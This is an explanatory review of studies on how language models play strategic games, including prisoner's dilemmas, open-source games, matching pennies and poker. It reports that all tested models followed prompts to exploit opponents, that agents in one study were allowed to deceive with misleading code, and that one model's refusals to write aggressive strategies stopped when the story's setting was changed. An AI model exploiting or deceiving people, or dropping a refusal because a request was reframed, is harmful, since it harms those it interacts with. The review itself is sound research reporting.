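Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for exactly ten rounds, with the full record of past moves in every prompt. Each pair of models played one game, and each model also played a copy of itself. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games, while the other four models never defected. GPT-5 therefore scored 32 points against each of them, and they scored 27. A score of 32 is the most any player can earn against tit-for-tat or grim trigger over ten rounds.

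Of the other four models, at least Claude and GPT-4o knew that defection pays when nothing follows. In a separate single-round version of the game, both defected in all 50 answers, as did GPT-5. Gemini defected in 42, and Llama cooperated every time. The last round of a ten-round game is the same problem, so Claude and GPT-4o could solve it but did not recognise it after a long run of cooperation. The required one-letter answer may be part of the reason, since it leaves a model that does not reason privately no room to notice. GPT-5, by contrast, ran at high reasoning effort.

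No model defected before the tenth round, so none of them followed backward induction. Against these opponents that was the right choice.

### Telling a model to exploit

Developers and users can also change a model's strategy through the prompt. Pal and colleagues tested nine one-sentence additions, four competitive, four altruistic and one neutral ("Play like a pro"). The table shows the closest known strategy for five of them.

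| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
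| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

All five models followed the instruction to exploit, but crudely, by defecting in every situation. In a long game, this earns no more than 3 points a round against any of the uninstructed one-round strategies, and only 1 against GPT-4o's, so it hurts the other side without earning more than cooperation would. A capable exploiter would first find out whom it was facing, which a fixed plan to defect doesn't allow.

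Always defecting makes sense for a player who only wants to finish ahead, but it is usually a bad way to collect points. GPT-5 defected when told to beat the other agent and kept cooperating when told to maximise its own points. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected under both instructions. The instruction to maximise points ended their cooperation even though it added no new information, since the original prompt had already defined the reward as the player's own total.

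The altruistic instructions carry the opposite risk, because someone who deploys an agent with one could make it easy to exploit. When told not to exploit others, Claude and GPT-4o stopped retaliating altogether, so a defector would score 5 points a round against them. A model can avoid exploiting others and still defend itself, as Forgiver does.

### Inferring strategies from game logs

Logs of real games are easier to collect than answers to every hypothetical situation. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained several classifiers to identify a player's strategy from its moves. They generated the training games by playing four scripts against each other (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift), with and without a 5% rate of random errors. The best classifier, a small neural network that processes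 the moves in order, was right about 94% of the time on games with errors. They then applied it to ten-round games between LLM agents and kept only classifications with more than 90% confidence.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B most often resembled win-stay lose-shift (46.5% of its labels). GPT-4o also leaned towards win-stay lose-shift (34.1%) and had the fewest always-defect labels (10.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels were mainly always cooperate (31.7%) and win-stay lose-shift (29.6%), and no label was clearly the most common for Mistral Large.

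These percentages are hard to interpret. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift equally well, and Huynh and colleagues counted a game towards every strategy that fitted. The classifier also chooses among only four strategies. In Pal and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger and Claude Sonnet 4's matched Forgiver, neither of which is among the four. A confidence above 90% means that one of the four fits much better than the other three, but the model could still be following a different strategy.

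The study also contradicts itself on its main findings. According to its conclusion, Llama defects frequently throughout, but its results show mostly win-stay lose-shift. Arabic prompts have the most always-defect labels in the main text, while English prompts have the most in the appendix.

In a more careful follow-up, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), who are much the same group, first check which of the four scripts match a record move for move. They separate records that fit one script, several or none, and use a neural network only where exact matching is inconclusive. They describe the result as a resemblance and don't claim to have identified the strategy a model is running.

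Their main experiment gives another reason for caution. They multiplied all the payoffs by constants ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the units but not the game. Five newer models (Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. Cooperation shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. At the smallest scales, all five cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative.

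A simple misreading could produce that last, absurd-looking result. The game states its payoffs as penalties, like years in prison: 6 each if both players choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and 0 for A and 10 for B if they differ. Choosing A is defection. If a selfish model mistook the penalties for rewards, it would choose B, which would always seem to give it a higher reward, and the researchers would record cooperation. A cooperative model making the same mistake would choose A, which would seem to give the pair the largest total, and they would record defection. Huynh and colleagues suspected Claude 3.5 Haiku of this mistake in Vietnamese games with small payoffs. The Chinese and Arabic prompts in the follow-up make the mistake easy, since they list penalties and then include an instruction to maximise reward. Researchers need to know that a model understood which outcomes were good before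 they infer its strategy from a log.

### Strategies written as programs

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) had models write out their strategies, so none had to be inferred. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in plain language, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python code. The researchers asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each style of prompt. A program can be read and tested before anyone uses it, which is an advantage over a model that decides move by move.

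Some models were more willing than others to write aggressive strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused when the prompt disguised the game as a story about academics sharing or hiding their findings, but it stopped refusing when the story was set in commercial engineering. Whether a model complies with a request to exploit may therefore depend as much on the setting as on the model. Pal and colleagues' prompt presented only a choice between L and R, which gave the models little to object to.

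*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows the results of 1,000-round matches between aggressive and cooperative programs written by the same model. For the right-hand column, the model listed the weaknesses of its strategy and rewrote the strategy before the matches.

| Model | First draft: aggressive, cooperative | After self-critique: aggressive, cooperative |
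|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.09, 1.55 | 2.57, 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.42, 1.41 | 2.18, 2.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89, 1.89 | 2.82, 2.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24, 1.24 | 2.29, 1.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40, 2.40 | 2.41, 2.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08, 1.07 | 1.43, 1.34 |

When two cooperative programs by the same model played each other under these prompts, they averaged about 2.7 to 3 points each, so aggression never scored better against them than cooperation did. Most of the cooperative programs resemble tit-for-tat and retaliate when the opponent defects. GPT-5.4 Mini's first drafts were the most hostile, cooperating in under 3% of rounds, and they earned barely more than mutual defection would. The model treated the instruction to be aggressive, like the instruction to exploit, as a request to defect nearly all the time.

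After self-critique, most of these models' aggressive programs improved by becoming less aggressive. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's first drafts, the cooperation rates of cooperative and aggressive programs differed by 56 percentage points, and after self-critique by only 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. Its revised programs scored 2.29 points a round against cooperative opponents, which scored 1.47. This is the clearest exploitation in the table, and it supports Willis and colleagues' warning that self-critique could be dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more competitive.

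In both studies, the programs then competed in populations of 12, where agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, until only one attitude remained. The figures below are for the first drafts and give the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. If attitude made no difference, this percentage would equal the aggressive agents' starting share of the population.

| Model | Start: a third aggressive | The same, with errors | Start: two thirds aggressive | The same, with errors |
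|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

Cooperative and neutral agents shared the remaining runs, but they played so similarly that it hardly matters which of them won.

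In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite, and most of the cooperative advantage disappeared. Strategies like tit-for-tat answer an accidental defection with a deliberate one, which the other side then copies. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points each under any steady rate of random flips. GPT-4o's cooperative programs averaged 2.62 against each other, so they must have been more forgiving than tit-for-tat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.99 to 2.07. The newer Claude seems to have the same problem, going from 12% aggressive outcomes to 60% when aggressive agents started in the majority.

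Self-critique also helped aggressive agents take over. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an equal start and no errors, the share of runs they took over rose from 2% to 23%. But Sonnet's revised aggressive agents average 2.43 points with each other, compared with 1.00 for the first drafts, so a takeover would do much less damage. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 2% to 21%, and the winners average only 1.49 points.

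The newer study concludes that the developer is the best predictor of the outcome and highlights Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose populations became entirely aggressive in up to 77% of runs. That figure comes from the hardest condition, with errors and an aggressive majority, where the neutral result is 67%. With first drafts, an equal start and no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash was as resistant to aggression as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out instead. Each developer's model also translated its own strategies into code, whereas GPT-4o translated all of them in the original study, so some of the differences may come from programming. The study mentions a later experiment by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models worsened group outcomes. Nobody has yet determined whether the size of the population or the way strategies spread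 explains the disagreement.

### Programs that read each other

Strategies written as programs can play open-source games, in which each program receives its opponent's code before choosing a move. This can make cooperation stable even in a single round. For example, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 points, and a player who switches to anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. An extra space in one player's code would end the cooperation, so a useful program has to analyze what its opponent's code does.

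Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can understand such code. They gave the models 239 strategies from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name. The test doesn't cover how a strategy responds to defection, so always cooperate and grim trigger both count as cooperative. A player who confused them would either miss a chance to exploit the first or lose the cooperation of the second.

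The researchers then had Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, write programs for both sides. Each program played ten rounds. Each agent then saw the other's code and the results and wrote a new program, ten times in all. One kind of agent maximised its payoff, a second did so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was allowed to deceive, for example with misleading code.

All three kinds of agent earned the most when paired with the cooperative agents, so there was some exploitation, but it was moderate. The cooperative agents devoted much of their effort to countering what they had seen in the opponent's last program. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o sorted the programs into these categories, so the counts depend on its judgement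 of each program's purpose.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' first programs inspected the opponent's code the most during play, but the agents soon settled on shorter programs that played variants of tit-for-tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute this to tit-for-tat being simple, nearly optimal and hard to exploit. A program that relies on reading the opponent's code can be fooled by code written to look cooperative, whereas tit-for-tat responds only to the opponent's moves. The agents still read each other's code between matches, when they had time to write a new program in response. About nine-tenths of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program.

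Familiarity probably helped too, since tit-for-tat appears throughout the literature that models learn from. The study's second game, the Coin Game, has no such well-known strategy. Two players move around a grid collecting coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. The programs for this game grew more complex over most of the ten rewrites, and one deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves. In the study's calculations of which kind of agent would spread through a population, both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but plain payoff maximisers displaced both in the Coin Game.

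## Zero-sum games: being unpredictable and beating predictable rivals

In a zero-sum game, a good player keeps its own moves unpredictable while it looks for habits in the opponent's. Most LLM agents tested so far struggle with both, and some of their wins over simple opponents come from a fixed habit that happens to suit the game.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested unpredictability with asymmetric matching pennies, a game in which two players, Row and Column, each pick one of two actions at the same time. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. The table gives the payoffs in multiples of a base prize, with Row's first.

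| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set *k* to 2, 4 or 8. When *k* is 2, the two players' payoffs always add up to 3, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. When *k* is 4 or 8 it isn't, but each player still does worse if the other can predict its choice.

In equilibrium, each side mixes its actions so that the other has nothing to gain by favouring either option. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns:

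- *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from Left
- 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from Right

These are equal only when *p* is 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns:

- *kq* + (1 − *q*) from Top
- *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q* from Bottom

These are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. A bigger prize for Top therefore reduces how often Column should play Left, but doesn't change how often Row should play Top. When *k* is 8, Column should play Left one time in eight.

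Foster gave this game to Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Every decision started a new conversation, and the prompt described a one-time game with another participant. With reasoning on and *k* at 8, all six models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row. People made the same mistake in the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, where 96% chose Top.

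At *k* = 2, the models' choices looked evenly split only because Foster had reversed the order of the options in half of the prompts. Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player.

In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium every time and then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply described the equilibrium as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. This isn't necessarily an error in a single game, since both actions earn the same against an opponent who randomizes correctly. Favoring one action becomes a weakness when many copies of a model face the same choice, because an opponent who has seen a few of them can predict the rest.

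As Column, Haiku came close to the right mix without trying to randomise. At *k* = 8, it played Left 16.7% of the time, compared with the correct 12.5%. In its replies, it usually argued for Right because Right has the larger equilibrium weight, but sometimes for Left because Left gives the two players more in total.

### Following a stated probability

A model could fail at this game by choosing the wrong probabilities for its actions or by failing to follow the right ones. To separate these causes, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models which probabilities to use. With reasoning on, Haiku and Gemini chose the action assigned the higher probability whenever the probabilities were unequal, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

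Earlier models did the same. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output "1" with 49% probability and got "0" nearly every time. All eight models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched abruptly from one answer to the other when the requested probability passed about 50%. They suspect that training on questions with one correct answer causes this, but they did not test it.

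Reasoning made some models more predictable. As Row at *k* = 8, Qwen3.8 played Top 65% of the time without reasoning and 99% of the time with it. In the task with stated probabilities, reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the problem. In the game, it pushed choices towards an even split whether or not that was the right mix.

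Showing the models their own past choices fixed the averages but made the models alternate too often. When Foster asked for a fair coin flip ten times in a row, five of the six models came within five points of 50%, but they switched from their previous choice 80% to 99% of the time. An opponent who could see the last move would easily predict the next one. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, while real coin flips would produce that split in only about 12.

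### What a random number generator repaired

Foster then let the models request random numbers between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, all six models did so in nearly every decision, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3 points, about what exact randomising would give with samples of that size.

In the matching-pennies game, the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool and what mix to aim for. The table shows how often they used it at *k* = 4 and 8, and how their choices at *k* = 8 changed. The last column shows how much an informed opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prize levels.

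| Model | Used the tool | Top as Row: without, with | Left as Column: without, with | Opponent's gain: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95%, 55% | 17%, 11% | 26%, −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 98%, 58% | 23%, 16% | 24%, 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 99%, 78% | 0%, 0% | 16%, 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 99%, 74% | 2%, 9% | 22%, 4% |
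| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 100%, 99% | 15%, 9% | 24%, 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 97%, 53% | 47%, 31% | 56%, 14% |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but rarely when one action offered a larger prize. Nemotron used it almost every time but aimed for the wrong mix as Column. At *k* = 8 it played Left 31% of the time, which is so often that Row could earn 3.14 by always playing Top, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium. Gemini made the opposite error and never played Left, which was much less exploitable because Row could earn only 2 by always playing Bottom.

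An opponent needs very little data to make these gains. Foster used half of a model's replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's action, then scored that action against the other half. For Haiku, Luna and Gemini, the opponent learned from only five replies per prompt, though it had the advantage of seeing replies to the exact prompt it would face. With the tool available, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, although the gain against Luna could still be as high as 9%.

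If users know the right mix of moves, Foster recommends that they specify it and supply the random numbers instead of leaving both to the model.

Models can also make unpredictable choices without a tool if the prompt tells them how. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompts the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. To choose among three options, a model might write "k7Qz", add up the characters' standard numerical codes (107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365), divide by 3 and use the remainder, 2, to pick the third option, counting from 0. The model's choice of each character may be somewhat biased, but adding up enough characters evens this out.

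Misaki and Akiba tested this prompt in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots that could see the full record of both sides' moves. Over 100 rounds per bot, the model scored about zero on average, which is what equilibrium play guarantees. It lost when the prompt only asked for random choices. The model could not score higher by exploiting patterns in the bots' play because it did not see the history.

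### Finding a pattern in rock-paper-scissors

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested whether models could find such patterns in the play of two rock-paper-scissors bots. After a win or a loss, each bot followed its rule for upgrading or downgrading 80% of the time. Upgrading means switching to the option that beats one's own last move, as from rock to paper, and downgrading means switching to the option that move beats, as from rock to scissors. After a tie, the bots moved at random.

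| Bot | After the bot wins | After the bot loses | Player's best move after losing | Player's best move after winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Repeats | Upgrades | Downgrade | Upgrade |
| Second | Downgrades | Repeats | Upgrade | Repeat |

Six models played three 50-round matches against each bot. On average, they finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.4 behind the second. People in an earlier experiment beat both, by 2.0 and 6.4 wins. A player who knew either bot's rule would finish about 30 wins ahead over 50 rounds, so the models fell far short of the best possible play, even against the bot they beat.

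The models probably beat the first bot without working out its rule. Whichever bot they faced, many of them downgraded after most of their losses, switching to the move that their last one would have beaten. This is the best reply to the first bot but the worst to the second. For example, if a model loses to the second bot with scissors against rock, it downgrades to paper while the bot downgrades to scissors, and the model loses again. The model then downgrades to rock and the bot to paper, and the model keeps losing until one of them breaks the pattern.

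DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost to the second bot by an average of 20.3 wins, more than half of the six models' combined deficit. GPT-4o had the best result, finishing 12.3 wins ahead of the first bot. Smaller differences between the models could easily be due to chance, because a player moving at random would have about a one-in-three chance of averaging at least three wins ahead or behind over three matches.

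### When to stop randomising

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, studied when models give up the safety of random play. The game is based on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each horse once. In each round, the faster horse wins a point, and equally fast horses split the point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each round, the program offered the model a randomly drawn horse, so the model only had to decide whether to use it.

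Yang classed Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini as weaker models, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as stronger ones. The weaker models mostly ignored the random suggestions, even when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium. With the same hint, the stronger models often followed the suggestions against one another but chose their own horses against the weaker models. They also won more often. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so steady wins suggest that the stronger models gained by not playing randomly. Each pair played only ten tournaments, though, so the results for any one pair are uncertain.

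Doubao kept racing its fastest horses early. If an opponent races its horses in the order 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, a player can answer with 1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and win six of the seven rounds. Randomising against a rival that never adapts would waste this opportunity.

But the winning order is just as easy to predict, and a rival that anticipates it can win six rounds itself by racing 2, 1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. If the rival will either keep its old habit or play this counter, the winning order beats random play only when the habit is more likely. A rival might also lose a few tournaments deliberately to encourage its opponent to use that order. Exploiting a weak opponent is therefore sensible when there is good evidence that it cannot adapt, but it is reckless to rely on its losses alone. Yang's experiment shows that the stronger models changed their play, but not whether they considered this risk.

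### How far models are from equilibrium poker

Poker requires a player to mix its actions across many hands so that its bets do not reveal its cards. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that plays close to equilibrium. The table gives selected results in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, adjusted for luck.

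| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 |
| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Random moves | −284.9 |

Every model lost to GTO Wizard AI, but models have improved a lot since GPT-4. Slumbot, the program that won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022. GPT-5.3 lost by a similar margin, though GTO Wizard AI may have changed in the years between the two matches.

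Some of GPT-5.3's losses came from misreading the cards, as it confused hands of one suit with hands of two suits about 2% of the time. It also bet too predictably. When the opponent opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 raised only with its best hands, so the opponent could tell from a raise that GPT-5.3 had one of them.

The benchmark barely penalises this second weakness. Provost and colleagues distinguish between actions that lose money even against a perfect opponent and sound actions that the player chooses too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it profits only from the first kind of mistake. An opponent that studied GPT-5.3 could therefore win more than 16 big blinds per 100 hands, possibly far more.

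A model can do well in public poker contests between LLMs by taking money from weak players, so its ranking depends on who enters, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played one another in 1,000-hand matches, and GPT-5.2 won an average of 143 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5, so GPT-5.2's rivals must have played badly, been very unlucky, or both. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 won an earlier five-day contest among nine models, and that the models struggled with bluffing and basic maths. Google DeepMind and Kaggle added two-player poker to their public Game Arena in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

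### Giving the model a poker solver

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested older models on simpler forms of poker in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*. In Leduc Hold'em, which uses only six cards, GPT-4.1 mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips over 100 games against two programs that had learned by trial and error. It lost 24 chips to CFR+, an algorithm that approximates equilibrium play. All eight LLMs lost to CFR+, but GPT-4o and o4-mini lost only 8 chips each, which could easily be bad luck because a player can lose as many as 14 chips in a single game.

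The models' explanations contained factual errors and did not always match their actions. GPT-4o favored folding a king and a ten because it judged the hand weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that it should fold a three and a ten, but then raised.

Dai and colleagues first tried to fix these problems by training Qwen2.5-7B on expert play. Its average result in Leduc against four conventional programs improved from −73 chips to −40.5. They then trained it to consult a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium actions, and the average rose to +6.8. Against CFR+ itself, it lost only 3 chips. The solver supplied the strategy, so this is evidence that a small model can learn to use good advice, not that it learned to play poker. Following the solver also gives up the extra chips a player could win by exploiting a weak opponent.

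### Departing from equilibrium to exploit a rival

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that is meant to recover some of that money. Before each move, a program gives the LLM the equilibrium strategy for its position and an estimate of the opponent's style, such as "conservative, 92.5%". The program updates this estimate after every game, giving most weight to the whole record and the rest to the last ten games. It also suggests considerations that the model may have missed in similar situations. The LLM then chooses whether to follow the equilibrium or depart from it.

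Chen and colleagues tested SAGE in Leduc Hold'em and two bidding games, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. In Liar's Dice, players make rising claims about all the dice, including hidden ones, until someone challenges. In Goofspiel, both players bid cards at the same time to win prize cards. The table gives the average payoff per game against six styles of opponent.

| Game | Plain LLM | Equilibrium strategy alone | LLM shown the equilibrium | SAGE |
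|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Goofspiel | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.41 | 2.74 |

The benefit of estimating the opponent's style is clearest in Goofspiel, where even the plain LLM scored higher than the equilibrium strategy. Removing the style estimate lowered SAGE's score by 0.97 points per game there, but by only 0.13 in Leduc and 0.06 in Liar's Dice. The test favored SAGE because its list of possible styles included styles that the test opponents used.

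In one Liar's Dice game, SAGE departed from the equilibrium strategy at little risk. That strategy assigned a 31% probability to bidding three threes and 29% to bidding two threes. SAGE predicted that its opponent, which it judged to be conservative, would raise the bid instead of challenging, so it made the lower bid. The opponent raised, and SAGE challenged and won. Both bids were part of the equilibrium mix, so either would have done equally well against an equilibrium player. Choosing between them based on the opponent's style would hurt SAGE only if the opponent noticed the pattern.

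SAGE's departures from the equilibrium can also lead to large losses, since nothing limits how far the LLM may stray. In Leduc, it lost an average of 2.97 chips per game over 60 games to the simpler agent that saw only the equilibrium strategy, which is unlikely to be due to luck. If SAGE had followed the equilibrium strategy in its own prompt, its expected loss would have been at most about 0.01 chips per game against any opponent.

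## Tests of whether models infer whom they face

A player can beat an opponent without understanding it. In hide-and-seek, a player who alternates between the two options can lose to the win-stay lose-shift script only in the first round, so they score at least 48 points (49 wins minus one loss) in a 50-round match. Xie and colleagues recorded one set of 20 matches in which Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 against this script every time. The model may have worked out the rule, but alternating out of habit would have given the same score. Against an opponent that learns, the model lost by an average of 13 points per match as the seeker and 16 as the hider.

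### From the record to the score

A player that understands its opponent uses past rounds to predict what the opponent will do, works out the best reply to that prediction, and plays it. The score then depends on what the opponent actually does, and something can go wrong at each step.

| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Record to forecast | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mistakes tit-for-tat for an always-defector |
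| Forecast to best reply | Qwen2.5-7B, as the seeker, predicts one hiding place and names the other as its best choice |
| Best reply to action | Qwen2.5-3B concludes that it should fold a poker hand, then raises |
| Action to score | The player makes the right move, but the opponent happens to make its less likely one |

The second failure was common. A hider should avoid the option it expects its opponent to pick, and a seeker should choose that option. When Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write down each step, its stated best choice followed this rule in 959 of 1,000 decisions as the hider but in only 394 of 1,000 as the seeker. In both roles, the model mostly picked a different option from the one it predicted.

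Luck affects the score even when a player chooses well. Against an opponent that picks one option 60% of the time, a player who always makes the right choice gains 10 points per match on average but still finishes behind in about 6% of matches. The score is also a poor measure of forecast quality, because a player who puts the chance of that option at 51% makes the same move as one who puts it at 95%.

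### Opponents that reason about the model

Xie and colleagues measured forecasts directly by using opponents whose beliefs a program calculates and records. A level-0 opponent estimates how often the other player picks each option. A level-1 opponent assumes the other player is level 0 and predicts its choice on that basis. A level-2 opponent assumes the other player could be level 0 or level 1 and judges which from the record of play.

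Suppose the opponent is hiding in either the shed or the house. So far, the opponent has mostly hidden in the house, and the seeker has mostly looked in the shed.

| Hider | What it expects of the seeker | Where it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | The seeker will look in the shed, as usual | House |
| Level 1 | The seeker has noticed the hider's habit and will look in the house | Shed |
| Level 2, facing a level-1 seeker | The seeker expects the hider to avoid the shed and will look in the house | Shed |

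The level-1 and level-2 hiders choose the shed for different reasons. If the hider had usually hidden in the shed instead, the level-1 hider would move to the house, but the level-2 hider would still choose the shed because its reasoning starts from the seeker's habit. People reason through more or fewer levels depending on the opponent they think they face, according to earlier work that Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*.

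Random choices would score zero on average against any of these opponents, so a model that keeps losing must be choosing in a pattern that its opponent can exploit. Larger models did not reliably do better against level 2. Qwen2.5-3B lost by 4.9 points per match as the seeker and 11.1 as the hider, less than the 72B version did. More reasoning effort did not steadily improve scores either. As the hider, GPT-OSS-20B averaged −1.6 points at low effort, −3.0 at medium and −2.3 at high. Gemma 4 31B improved from about −19 to −1.8 with thinking turned on, which is close to the zero expected from random choices, but the two runs also used different software. Each of these averages comes from 20 matches, so differences of a few points mean little.

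Asking for a prediction before the move had helped GPT-4 take turns in the Battle of the Sexes, but it had mixed effects here. It raised GPT-5.4's score against level 2 by 9 points per match when the model was the hider, but made no detectable difference when it was the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 to 32 points less per match against win-stay lose-shift when it had to write out the same steps, although the prompts in that comparison also differed in other ways.

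Training improved play more clearly than it improved understanding. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the right reply, and its average score against level 2 rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. But this version lost to GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points per match when it played as the hider. A second version, trained to write out its prediction and best reply before moving, also improved against level 2 in both roles, but in a test on six recorded matches its forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. The researchers rewarded a third version for accurate forecasts and consistent steps. It gave a best choice that fitted its prediction 99% of the time, but its forecasts were still less accurate than a constant 50%.

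### What GPT-5.4 could do with the right belief

Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 recorded matches and varied the information in the prompt. The table, calculated from their results, shows the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the model's forecast and the opponent's true probability of choosing an option.

| Information besides the record | Sample | Typical forecast error |
|---|---|---|
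| None | 24 matches, 216 decisions | 25 percentage points |
| None, but the model also had to state the opponent's belief | The same 24 matches | 24 points |
| The model's own estimate of the opponent's belief | 6 matches, 54 decisions | 21 points |
| The opponent's true belief | The same 6 matches | 12 points |

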